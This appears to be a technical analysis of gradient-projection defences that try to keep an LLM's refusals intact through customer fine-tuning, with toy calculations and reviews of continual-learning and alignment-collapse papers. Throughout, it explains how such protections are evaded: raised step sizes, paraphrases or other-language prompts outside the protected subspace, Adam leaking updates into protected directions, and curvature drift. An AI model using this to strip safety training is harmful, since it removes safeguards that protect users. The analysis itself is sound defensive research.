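In a small example, a single unit has three weights that all start at zero. An output of 0 means the model refuses, and an output of 1 means it complies. The provider protects the prompt (1, 0, 0). A customer then fine-tunes on the paraphrase (0.8, 0.6, 0) with a target of 1, using the loss ½(output − target)² and a step size of 0.1.

Without projection, each step moves the weights along the paraphrase by 0.1 times the remaining error. The paraphrase has squared length 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so each step removes a tenth of the remaining error in its output. The error falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

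Projection removes the component along (1, 0, 0), leaving an update along (0, 0.6, 0). Each step now changes the output on the paraphrase by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times as much as it would without projection. The error is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.964 per step and falls below 1% of its initial value after 126 steps. Relearning takes nearly three times as many steps with the constraint, but the constraint does not prevent it.

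Meanwhile the first weight has stayed at zero, so the output on the stored prompt is still exactly 0, and a test on that prompt alone would show complete success. A fair test needs harmful prompts that are in neither the protected set nor the fine-tuning data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) meets the fine-tuning half of this requirement. It fine-tunes on 10 harmful examples and tests on separate benchmark prompts, which distinguishes a general loss of refusal from memorising the ten.

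The same reasoning works for any input x and any protected subspace. Let M be a matrix whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors spanning the subspace. The share of the input's squared length that lies outside it is

s = ‖(I − MMᵀ)x‖² / ‖x‖²,

and after n steps the error is (1 − ηs‖x‖²)ⁿ times its original size. **The speed of relearning on an input is proportional to the share of its squared length outside the protected subspace.** The table applies this rule to inputs of length 1 with a step size of 0.1. The cosine measures how closely the input aligns with the protected subspace.

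| Share outside the subspace | Cosine | Steps until the error is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 44 |
| 0.36 | 0.8 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 459 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 4,603 |
| 0 | 1 | never |

The model therefore relearns a very close paraphrase slowly, but only a share of exactly zero prevents relearning. The provider could make the share zero by also protecting (0, 1, 0), but then the model couldn't learn any harmless request made up of the same two directions either.

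Projection is more effective against accidental relearning. If the customer trains only on (0.8, 0.6, 0) without projection, completing the training would also raise the output for a second paraphrase, (0.8, 0, 0.6), to 0.64, because the two paraphrases share their first component. With projection, the second output stays at 0 because that component is protected. The behaviour then spreads only to inputs that overlap with the training data outside the protected subspace. Projection would therefore reduce the damage from a customer accidentally including one harmful example, but an attacker can supply many different ones.

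### What a delay is worth

In the example, the customer could cancel the delay by raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.28, which brings relearning back to 44 steps. A provider can cap the step size and the number of steps, but honest customers with difficult tasks may need a large step size and many steps.

Research on immunization, which aims to make models hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes, has met the same problem. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define difficulty as slow convergence of gradient descent. In their linear models, how much harmful training can be slowed depends on the angles between the main directions of the harmful data and those of the ordinary data. If the directions match perfectly, in the same order of importance, no choice of features can make both harmful training as slow as possible and ordinary training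 as fast as possible. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a newer method on language models and concludes that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Harmfulness rose again when the attacker used a higher learning rate or trained for 20 passes over the data.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of defences that slow training, an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast convergence by enlarging the model. The resources this takes grow only linearly. A customer who can only upload data cannot enlarge the model, so slowing training is more useful to a provider that keeps control of its model than to someone who releases the weights.

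### From one unit to a deep network

A deep network is not linear in its weights, but it can behave almost as if it were when fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Let φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) be the gradient of an output on input x, taken with respect to all the weights at the start of fine-tuning. In the linear approximation, a step on x with error e changes the output on another input x′ by

−ηe φ(x′)·φ(x).

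The dot product φ(x′)·φ(x) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which replaces the dot product of the inputs used for the single unit. The rule for the speed of relearning therefore still applies, with φ(x) in place of x and the stored gradients spanning the protected subspace. Two prompts count as similar if training on them would change the weights in similar ways, however different their wording.

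For the layer-by-layer methods, the overall share is a weighted average of each layer's share, so a paraphrase that looks almost identical to a stored prompt in most layers can still be relearned fairly quickly through one layer where it looks different.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, work this out for OGD, assuming that the kernel stays constant. They prove that outputs do not change on old training examples whose gradients are in memory, but the theorem does not extend to other inputs. They also give a formula for where training ends up. For a single new example with starting output f₀ and target y, it reduces to

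f₀ + (κ / (κ + λ)) (y − f₀),

where κ is the squared length of the projected gradient and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the previous weights. With no penalty, the fraction equals 1 for any κ above zero, so relearning always finishes.

With a penalty, relearning stops short of the target. For the paraphrase above, κ is 0.36, so λ = 1 would stop relearning at 26% of the way there. The same penalty would stop learning at 50% for a harmless example of length 1 that is orthogonal to the protected prompt. Adding a penalty to projection can therefore leave a permanent gap, whereas projection alone only delays relearning, but the penalty also limits harmless learning. More data narrows the gap, and ten copies of the paraphrase would bring relearning to 78%.

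*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) extends the comparison from single inputs to whole tasks. It measures the angles between the subspace spanned by the old task's gradients and the one spanned by the new task's. In ordinary training, small angles mean a high risk of forgetting. Applied to safety, this implies that the data most likely to disturb a refusal by accident are also the data whose updates projection restrains most.

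### Where the linear picture fails

The NTK argument holds only if gradients stay roughly the same throughout training. Bennani and colleagues tested this by comparing OGD with a version that recomputes the gradients of stored examples after every task. On rotated handwritten digits, recomputing cut average forgetting from 17.8 to 8.6 percentage points, so outdated gradients had caused about half of the forgetting. On two collections of photographs, where the networks had many more weights per training example, recomputing made no real difference. Those networks still forgot about 21 and 13 points, so outdated gradients cannot explain all forgetting.

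Language models satisfy the linearity assumption only some of the time. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Training consistently followed the linear approximation on eight of the tasks, and did so more often when they phrased the task as filling a blank in a natural sentence, as in pretraining. Their theoretical explanation assumes that a sufficiently wide model already solves the task before fine-tuning. It does not cover relearning, because a model that refuses a request is far from giving the answer the attacker wants, even if it has the knowledge.

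The rule also depends on the optimizer. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry, and Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel for this case. Take the paraphrase (0.995, 0.1, 0), with (1, 0, 0) protected as before. Only 1% of its squared length lies outside the protected subspace, so ordinary gradient descent would relearn it about 100 times more slowly. A sign-based step moves each permitted weight by the same amount, however small its gradient. It would change the output by 0.1 units per step with projection and 1.095 without, a slowdown of only 11 times. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative, so the table probably overstates the delays for close paraphrases.

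Penalising movement away from the starting weights can keep a network closer to its linear approximation during training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) tested such a penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap between the network and its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, but fell to 75% with a penalty five times stronger. On film-review sentiment, weak penalties widened the gap, while stronger ones narrowed it.

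## Estimating the protected subspace from samples

The calculations so far treated the protected subspace as known, but a provider would have to estimate it from a sample of prompts. The estimate will leave out some directions because they look unimportant in the sample, and others because they never occur in it.

### Which directions to keep

Protecting every direction that occurs in the sample is rarely practical. The input to a language model's layer is typically a vector with a few thousand dimensions, and each token adds one such vector to the sample, so a few hundred prompts can leave no direction free. GPM and Adam-NSCL both leave the weaker directions unprotected, but they use different cut-offs.

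Take a layer with four inputs whose stored activations have singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.5. The square of a singular value is the activations' total squared length along one direction. Here the squares are 100, 25, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 126.25. GPM protects the k strongest directions, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ ε × (sum of all the squares),

and ε is a threshold that the user picks. Adam-NSCL frees every direction with

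λ ≤ a·λ_min,

where the λs are the singular values of the matrix C, λ_min is the smallest of them and the user picks a. Since C is an average of xxᵀ over the inputs, its singular values are the squares above divided by the number of inputs, which cancels out of the rule.

| Rule | Directions protected | Squared activation left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPM, ε = 0.95 | 2 | 0.99% |
| GPM, ε = 0.99 | 2 | 0.99% |
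| GPM, ε = 0.995 | 3 | 0.20% |
| GPM, ε = 0.999 | 4 | 0% |
| Adam-NSCL, a = 3 | 3 | 0.20% |
| Adam-NSCL, a = 50 | 2 | 0.99% |
| Adam-NSCL, a = 150 | 1 | 20.8% |

At ε = 0.999 the layer can no longer learn anything. Adam-NSCL always frees at least the weakest direction, but its cut-off depends entirely on how weak that direction is. If the last singular value were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a = 50 would protect three directions instead of two, while GPM at 0.99 would still protect two. The rule uses squared singular values, so applying a = 50 to the values 10, 5, 1 and 0.5 themselves would protect nothing.

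Adam-NSCL's updates can interfere with earlier tasks unless the freed directions have singular values of exactly zero, although Li and colleagues describe the updates as strictly avoiding interference. In the example, moving one row of the weights by one unit along the third direction changes the outputs on the stored data by a total squared amount of 1, compared with 100 for the same move along the first direction. The projection therefore prevents most of the interference, but not all.

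Saha and colleagues used thresholds between 0.95 and 1 for GPM. On CIFAR-100, they started at 0.97 and raised the threshold by 0.003 with each new task. When they lowered the threshold, outputs on old data changed more and forgetting increased. In the ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues checked, the exposed share with a = 50 ranged from 0.0003% to 2.3% per layer and was generally larger in later layers.

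These shares are averages, so a prompt can have no protection even when the average exposed share is small. Suppose 99 stored activations point along one axis and one points along another, all with length 1. The first axis accounts for 99% of the squared length, so GPM with ε = 0.99 protects only that axis. The exposed share is 1% overall, but it is 0% for 99 of the activations and 100% for the last one. That is a good trade-off for a continual learner, but a provider trying to protect a refusal would have left one kind of request completely unprotected, even though that request was in its sample.

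### How many samples

Farajtabar and colleagues also varied the number of gradients OGD stores per task, usually 200, when training a network on upright digits and then on rotated ones. With 20, 200 and 2,000 stored gradients of the correct class, final accuracy on the upright digits was 76.4%, 82.9% and 87.1%. They describe the returns beyond 200 as diminishing, which is right per gradient, since the first 180 extra gradients added 6.5 points and the next 1,800 added 4.2. But when they stored gradients for all the classes, the second tenfold increase raised accuracy more than the first (6.7 points against 4.2), so 200 was not close to a ceiling.

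Storing many more takes a lot of memory because each gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 200 gradients at two bytes per number would occupy 3.2 terabytes. Bennani and colleagues had to use smaller networks for their photograph experiments because OGD ran into memory limits.

Doan and colleagues reduce the memory needed with a variant called PCA-OGD, which computes gradients for a larger sample, up to 3,000 examples, and stores only the strongest directions among them. How well this works depends on how evenly the gradients spread across directions. The table gives the percentage of the gradients' variance that the strongest directions account for.

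| Directions kept | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.1 | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| 50 | 53.3 | 81.1 | 72.3 |
| 200 | 71.7 | 90.7 | 86.0 |
| 500 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 93.2 |

On rotated digits, 100 of these directions worked about as well as 200 randomly chosen gradients. On permuted digits, the variant helped little, and even the best 200 directions left 28% of the variance unprotected. A refusal that covers one narrow subject might behave more like the rotated digits, and a policy against many unrelated kinds of harm more like the permuted ones, but this would have to be measured.

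GPM also used small samples, of 100 to 300 images per task. One layer of its CIFAR-100 network takes 2,048 numbers as input. For that layer, Saha and colleagues used 125 images and protected 98 directions after the first task. Since 125 vectors can span at most 125 dimensions, most of the images must have added a new direction, and a larger sample would probably have revealed many more.

Yet GPM showed almost no forgetting on that benchmark, even though the test used 1,000 images per task that were not in the sample. Missing directions evidently did little harm when the test images came from the same source as the sample. Accuracy can also miss changes in the network's outputs, because a correctly classified image stays correct until another class scores higher than the right one.

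*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* avoids sampling error by finding the free directions from the weights alone. But if safety training changed the weights only slightly, and in directions where they were already weak, this method would treat those directions as free, and training on a customer's data could overwrite the suppression.

### Memory, overlap and stale gradients

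In the linear approximation, the changes in a network's outputs on old data are ΦΔθ, where each row of Φ is the gradient of one old output and Δθ is the total change in the weights. Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of this vector. For ordinary training on one new task, they prove that

forgetting ≤ σ₁² · cos²θ · m².

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of Φ, θ is the smallest angle between the two tasks' gradient subspaces, and m measures how much the network still has to learn on the new task. For PCA-OGD with d stored directions, the bound becomes

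forgetting ≤ σ²_{d+1} · cos²α · cos²β · m²,

where α and β are the smallest angles that the old and new tasks' gradients make with the free subspace. The first factor now depends on the strongest direction that the method discarded. If the singular values of Φ were 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, storing two directions would cut that factor from 100 to 1. Storing all of them would make it zero, which agrees with Bennani and colleagues' theorem that outputs on fully stored examples never change.

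When the network's outputs already match the new targets, the factor m is zero and nothing is forgotten. A model that already handles a customer's harmless work well has little left to learn from it, but has a great deal to learn from harmful data, because its refusals are far from the answers in that data. With the same stored directions, the bound therefore permits much more forgetting in an attack than in ordinary use. The bound also covers only the examples in Φ.

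Doan and colleagues compared methods on 15 rotated-digit tasks. Average forgetting was 29.6 points without protection, 16.5 with OGD and 11.7 with PCA-OGD. A-GEM, which keeps old examples and recomputes their gradients during training, did slightly better at 9.9. Doan and colleagues cite this recomputing as an advantage, because the gradients that OGD and PCA-OGD store become outdated.

How quickly such gradients go stale seems to depend on the size of the network relative to its data. Refreshing them after every task roughly halved OGD's forgetting on rotated digits and cut it from 9.7 to 6.0 points on permuted digits, in networks with about two weights per training example. Refreshing made no difference in Bennani and colleagues' two photograph experiments, where the networks had 28 and 1,166 weights per example. Doan and colleagues measured the kernel directly and found that it kept changing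 with every task on the digits but barely changed after the first task on CIFAR-100.

A language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, has 1.6 million weights per example, so by that measure it should be fairly safe from staleness. But the ratio is only a rough guide, and RoBERTa's failure to follow the linear approximation on several tasks is a reason not to rely on it.

Refreshing the gradients during a customer's training run takes extra computation, and it protects whatever the model outputs at that moment. If the refusal has already weakened, the new gradients preserve the weakened version, so the provider would also have to compare the outputs with the original ones and correct any drift.

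The layer-by-layer methods have a related problem. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* points out that disturbing old tasks through an imperfect projection also makes later estimates of the free subspace less accurate. It therefore keeps only the part common to the old and new estimates, and tightens the constraint as tasks accumulate. A trade-off remains because, as the paper proves, a larger free subspace helps new learning but weakens retention.

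### Sampling a forbidden behaviour

GPM's success with 125 images depended on the test images resembling the stored ones. A forget set or a collection of refused prompts is a sample from an open-ended range of inputs, and later prompts may not resemble it.

If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the source a provider samples from, 200 random prompts will miss it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, the probability is 82%. More sampling solves that problem, but it can't help with a language or format that the source does not contain.

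Suppose a layer represents the subject of a request along its first axis, English along the second and French along the third. A large set of English prompts about weapons protects the first two axes. A French version of such a request, (0.8, 0, 0.6), has 36% of its squared length outside the protected subspace, so projection would slow its relearning but not prevent it. A million more English prompts would not slow it any further, but a few French ones could add the third axis to the protected subspace. Real layers don't separate subject and language this cleanly, and how far the protection extends to French depends on how much the representations of English and French requests overlap.

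The variety of the sample therefore matters more than its size, and the threshold has to preserve that variety. If French prompts make up 1% of the sample, an energy threshold of 99% may still discard the directions specific to them, as in the earlier example with 100 activations. A provider could instead apply the threshold to each language and format separately and protect all the resulting directions, though this would leave a smaller free subspace.

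It could also check its coverage before any customer arrives by leaving one language out of the sample, estimating the subspace from the rest and calculating what share of the missing language's activations falls outside that subspace. A large share would be a clear warning, but a small one would be reassuring only about the languages and formats that someone had thought to test.

### The SAILS argument

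A provider might look for the few directions that represent safety and protect those for every input, instead of collecting ever more prompts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that raw activations are the wrong place to look for these directions. Activations are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept and has its own direction.

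They suppose that r concepts differ between safe and unsafe responses, with r at least 2, and that the directions of these concepts span a subspace S. The direct method averages the activations over safe responses and over unsafe ones, then subtracts. If P is the projector onto S and P̂ the projector onto the estimate, the recovery error is E = ‖P̂ − P‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The difference of the averages lies inside S, so

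E² = 1 + r − 2·1 = r − 1.

The 1 and the r are the dimensions of the two subspaces, and the last term is twice their overlap. With five concepts, the error is 2 no matter how large the sample is. The autoencoder's error has a proven upper bound that shrinks towards zero as the autoencoder's directions approach the true ones.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion about polysemantic activations. The error has a floor because the direct method returns only one vector, which can't span r dimensions. The proof doesn't use polysemanticity, so the floor would be the same if every concept had its own neuron. A provider could compute separate differences for weapons, fraud and self-harm. If k such differences were independent and lay in S, the same calculation would give E² = r − k, which reaches zero at k = r without an autoencoder. GPM and PCA-OGD keep many directions, so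 the floor doesn't apply to them.

The favourable result for the autoencoder partly assumes its own conclusion, because it requires each concept to have a dedicated feature whose direction lies within a distance ν of the true one. With four concepts at right angles to one another and ν = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.5, well below the direct method's floor of 1.73. Once ν exceeds about 0.23, the bound is higher than that floor. Nobody can measure ν in a real model, because the true directions are unknown.

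Both results also assume that concepts unrelated to safety have exactly the same average in safe and unsafe responses. In real collections, the two groups differ in other ways too. If the unsafe responses were longer, for example, both estimates would include a feature for length.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Wang, Ma and colleagues used the autoencoder's directions as the starting point for LoRA safety training. On Gemma-2-9B, an openly available model, the share of safe responses reached 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for LoRA with the usual random start. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, strengthening the chosen features made responses to harmful prompts up to 32% less toxic, and weakening them made responses more toxic, so the features influence the behaviour. But a random start is a weak baseline, and a subspace of the same size built from several direct comparisons would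 be a fairer one. The experiments also measure only how well safety training works when it starts in this subspace, not whether protecting the subspace would stop later fine-tuning from undoing that training.

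## Optimizer and curvature effects that break the constraint

Even if a provider finds the right protected subspace before fine-tuning, the weights can still move into it. The optimizer can turn a gradient that has no component in that subspace into a step that does. The directions that matter to a refusal can also change as the weights move, so a constraint that was right at the start may become wrong.

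### How Adam undoes a projection

Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so projecting the gradient also projects the step. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then changes each weight by

−η m / √v,

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division gives weights with small gradients about the same step size as weights with large ones. This often speeds up training, but it also changes the direction of the step.

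Take two weights with the protected direction (2, 1), and suppose that projection has produced the gradient (1, −2). The dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the gradient satisfies the constraint. On Adam's first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so every entry becomes 1 or −1. The step is proportional to (1, −1), whose dot product with (2, 1) is 1. The share of its squared length in the protected direction is

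1² / (5 × 2) = 10%,

where 5 and 2 are the squared lengths of (2, 1) and (1, −1).

If the protected direction were (1, 0), nothing would leak, because the projected gradient's first entry would be zero and Adam would leave it at zero. But the protected directions of a real network usually mix many weights. The leak also tends to grow with the number of protected directions. If a gradient has many entries that follow a bell curve and each is replaced with its sign, 64% of the resulting vector's squared length lies along the original gradient. When nearly all directions are protected, nearly all of the other 36% lies in the protected directions.

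Saha and Roy (2023) ran into this problem in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* when they trained agents on Atari games in sequence. They used GPM and their own variant, which allows reduced movement along the less important protected directions. When they projected the gradients before passing them to Adam, agents trained with either method forgot old games about as badly as agents trained without protection. Over three games, the total score stayed near that of an agent that remembers only its latest game. Projecting Adam's output instead solved the problem. Wang and colleagues had already used that order in Adam-NSCL, but most earlier projection methods used plain gradient descent, where the order makes no difference.

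### Where to apply the projection

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured the leak in a language model. Their method protects the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, so it needs no old data. If the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions, an update ΔW becomes

(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ).

What remains after projection reads only from unprotected input directions and writes only to unprotected output directions. In the test, 99% of the singular directions were protected, so the unprotected part of a square matrix was 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

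Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for 60 Adam steps on eight simple completions, such as the capital of France. Every version learned these almost perfectly. They then measured how much of the weight change lay in protected directions and how much the loss on four unrelated sentences had risen from about 2.81 per token before fine-tuning.

| Where the projection acts | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
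|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| On the gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| On the gradient, then on the cumulative change after each step | 0% | 3.28 |
| On the update that Adam applies | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the gradient prevented most of the damage, even though most of the weight change still ended up in protected directions. Re-projecting the cumulative weight change kept it out of those directions completely but did over four times as much damage as projecting only the gradient. The share of weight change in protected directions is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

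Chavan and colleagues attribute the damage from re-projection to badly scaled steps. Adam's step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so if projection removes most of a gradient, Adam enlarges what is left. Suppose the original gradient in the two-weight example was (5, 0), which also projects to (1, −2). Projecting both before and after Adam gives a first step proportional to (0.6, −1.2), while projecting only after Adam gives one proportional to (0.2, −0.4). Both steps obey the constraint, but the first is three times as long.

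Projecting Adam's output has its own drawback, because a small enough step is no longer guaranteed to lower the new task's loss. For example, if the original gradient is (9, 2), its projection is again (1, −2), but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which projects to (−0.2, 0.4). This points in the opposite direction to (1, −2), so a small step raises the loss. The reversal evidently did not prevent learning in the Qwen test, but it could make a customer's training stall or behave erratically.

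This was a very small test, and the four sentences measured general language ability rather than refusals. A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on four subjects to compare their method with OPLoRA, which resembles the re-projection scheme because it trains low-rank matrices between fixed projectors. When both methods protected the same share of directions, average performance on general benchmarks fell by about 8 points with OPLoRA and by less than 2 with theirs. The low-rank matrices may account for some of that difference.

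Weight decay also pushes updates into the protected subspace. Many versions of Adam shrink every weight slightly at each step, which moves a matrix along its own strongest directions. Projecting the whole applied update removes this movement, but projecting only the gradient does not. Chavan and colleagues set weight decay to zero in the Qwen test, so the 69% leak came from Adam's rescaling alone. They also left some parameters, such as the normalisation scales, unconstrained, so a leak of zero refers only to the matrices they projected.

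### When projection is only partial

Some methods reduce the gradient in protected directions without removing it, to give new tasks more room. Adam can cancel this reduction. Suppose the first weight is protected, its gradient stays at 4, and the method halves it to 2. Both m and √v then settle at 2, and their ratio is 1. Without protection they would both settle at 4 and the ratio would still be 1, so the method has no effect on that weight's step.

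Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, propose calculating m from the reduced gradient but v from the original one. In the example, this makes the ratio 2/4, restoring the intended halving. They tested this on a language model with 256 million weights that learned eight kinds of text in turn. Their measure of forgetting was 12.6 for unprotected training, 11.0 when the gradient was halved in the usual way, and 9.1 for the corrected version.

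They also rescaled v in the uncorrected version so that its step size in protected directions was close to the corrected version's. Forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4, so the inflated steps explain about 80% of the difference. They don't explain all of it, since Hu and colleagues saw an improvement of 0.9 even with an optimizer that has no v to correct.

When the gradients of successive tasks overlapped heavily, the existing projection methods scored 12.5 to 12.8, barely better than unprotected training at 13.2. Hu and colleagues count Adam-NSCL among the methods that pass a projected gradient through both of Adam's averages, although its inventors designed it to project Adam's output. Its score of 12.5 is therefore weak evidence against projecting that output.

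Correcting v alone made matters worse in this harder test, with a score of 14.1. The version that worked, at 9.4, also adjusts the strength of protection to

α = 0.5 (1 − s),

where s is a running average of the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the protected subspace. For a provider guarding a refusal, this rule works backwards. If harmless data give s = 0.1, the method removes up to 45% of the gradient's protected component. If harmful data push directly against the refusal and give s = 0.8, it removes at most 10%. The rule suits a learner that needs to acquire an overlapping task, whereas the provider wants to prevent exactly that.

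### The Alignment Instability Condition

Projecting the applied update keeps the weights out of a fixed subspace. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that such constraints give only temporary protection because the fine-tuning loss is curved. They describe a safety skill by the responses that a model should ideally give, such as refusals, and measure damage as the average fall in the log-probability of those responses. If the model starts out giving them with the ideal probabilities, a small weight change Δθ causes damage of about

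½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. The sensitive subspace consists of the d directions with the largest response.

Let P be the projector onto this subspace, g the fine-tuning gradient at the start, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

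1. The skill depends on few directions. Each of the d largest eigenvalues of F is at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most a small number ε.
2. Fine-tuning starts almost entirely outside them, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature turns the path towards them, with ‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The argument uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, in which the weights move at the rate −g(θ). The gradient changes along the way, so the path also has an acceleration, equal to Hg at the start. After training time t (roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps),

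θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + O(t³),

where θ* is the starting point and O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³. By the second condition, the term with t contributes almost nothing in the sensitive subspace. The term with t² does contribute, and since damage grows with the square of the displacement, it grows as t⁴, with a leading term of at least γ²t⁴/8.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be −b − ab and the safety damage ½a², with both weights starting at zero. The initial gradient is (0, −1), so training at first changes only b. The gradient with respect to a is −b, so once b is positive, training increases a as well. The weight a reaches about 0.005 by time 0.1 and 0.02 by time 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

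Springer and colleagues use the t⁴ law to explain why safety can seem to fail suddenly. Their general proof shows that the damage is at least a term in t⁴ minus an error of order t³. For small t, the error can be larger than the t⁴ term (at t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴), so the proof doesn't establish the law for every case that meets the condition. The law does hold in the two-weight model, and it may hold widely.

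### What changes when the projector acts at every step

The theorem describes ordinary training that merely happens to start orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. A projection defence changes the training itself, so that the weights move at the rate

−(I − P) g(θ).

All movements then lie in the free subspace, and so does their sum, so P(θ(t) − θ*) = 0 at all times, however strongly the loss curves. In the two-weight model, the projector removes the gradient with respect to a at every step, so a stays at zero. The drift that Springer and colleagues derive therefore disappears, provided the optimizer does not reintroduce it.

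Two problems remain, both from treating the safety damage as a fixed quadratic function. The sensitive subspace can rotate as the weights move, and the approximation omits higher-order terms. A network with output w₁w₂ shows both. If the projector is computed at (1, 1) and then held fixed, the weights can still move to (1 + s, 1 − s), where the output has fallen from 1 to 1 − s². If the damage is half the squared error in the output, it equals s⁴/2. The damage again grows as the fourth power of s, even under perfect projection, but here the cause is the curvature of the network rather than that of the fine-tuning loss.

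Springer and colleagues show that if F changes smoothly, the sensitive subspace rotates by an angle at most proportional to the distance the weights have moved, divided by the gap between the smallest eigenvalue counted as sensitive and the next one down. A larger gap therefore limits the rotation more tightly. Their bound subtracts the effect of rotation from the drift. Both are of order t², so the result holds only if the drift is larger, although they describe the effect of rotation as minor.

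The exact layer-by-layer guarantee avoids these problems on stored prompts because it doesn't rely on slopes. Methods that protect output gradients or the strongest Fisher directions have no such guarantee, and long training runs weaken them most.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested two of their predictions, neither of which involved a projection defence. To check that safety depends on few directions, they estimated F from 100 safe responses, one group of weights at a time, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. But the sample size guaranteed some of this concentration, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, out of a possible 4,096 in their case.

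They also calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀ F ΔW, where ΔW is the total weight change written as one long vector. A higher score should mean more damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones, including bad medical advice. But it failed to single out 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected because they were especially effective at breaking safety. Since the score uses the final weight change, a provider can't use it to predict damage before fine-tuning.

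With LoRA, the score did not track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which the original F doesn't describe. Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on dialogue summaries or school mathematics left its harmfulness rating at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before. These two runs show that benign fine-tuning need not cause measurable harm, though Springer and colleagues' claim that damage is "structurally inevitable" under the condition may still be true.

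They did not measure γ, the quadratic drift or the t⁴ growth in a language model, and they say the necessary curvature calculations take too much compute. The full matrix H is far too large to compute, but a direct test seems feasible because the condition needs only the product Hg. One can approximate Hg by taking a small trial step along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes.

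Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found some evidence that safety curvature changes during fine-tuning. They measured the largest eigenvalue of F for refusals in each group of weights, before and after training on 100 harmless examples. This eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer but fell in most middle layers. For science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. A provider that chose which directions to protect by their initial importance could therefore leave out some that later matter much more.

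The rise may be partly a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues built F from the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Those gradients are small when the model is almost certain to refuse and grow as refusal becomes less likely, whatever the cause. The eigenvalue also measures only how sensitive the model is in its most sensitive direction, not whether that direction has rotated.

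Fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen for low gradient conflict with safety damaged refusals about as much as fine-tuning on random or high-conflict ones. This fits the idea that a safe starting direction is not enough, though low conflict is not the same as orthogonality. Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that seeks flatter regions of the loss. Like LoRA, it reduced the early decline in safety, but both methods protected less well as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

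### Refreshing the basis

The right directions may change during training, so Chavan and colleagues recalculate them every 10 or 100 steps by finding the strongest singular directions of the current weights. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-8B over four subjects. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 71.0 on the new subjects and 81.0 on general benchmarks.

| Refresh interval | Accuracy on the new subject | General benchmarks |
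|---|---|---|
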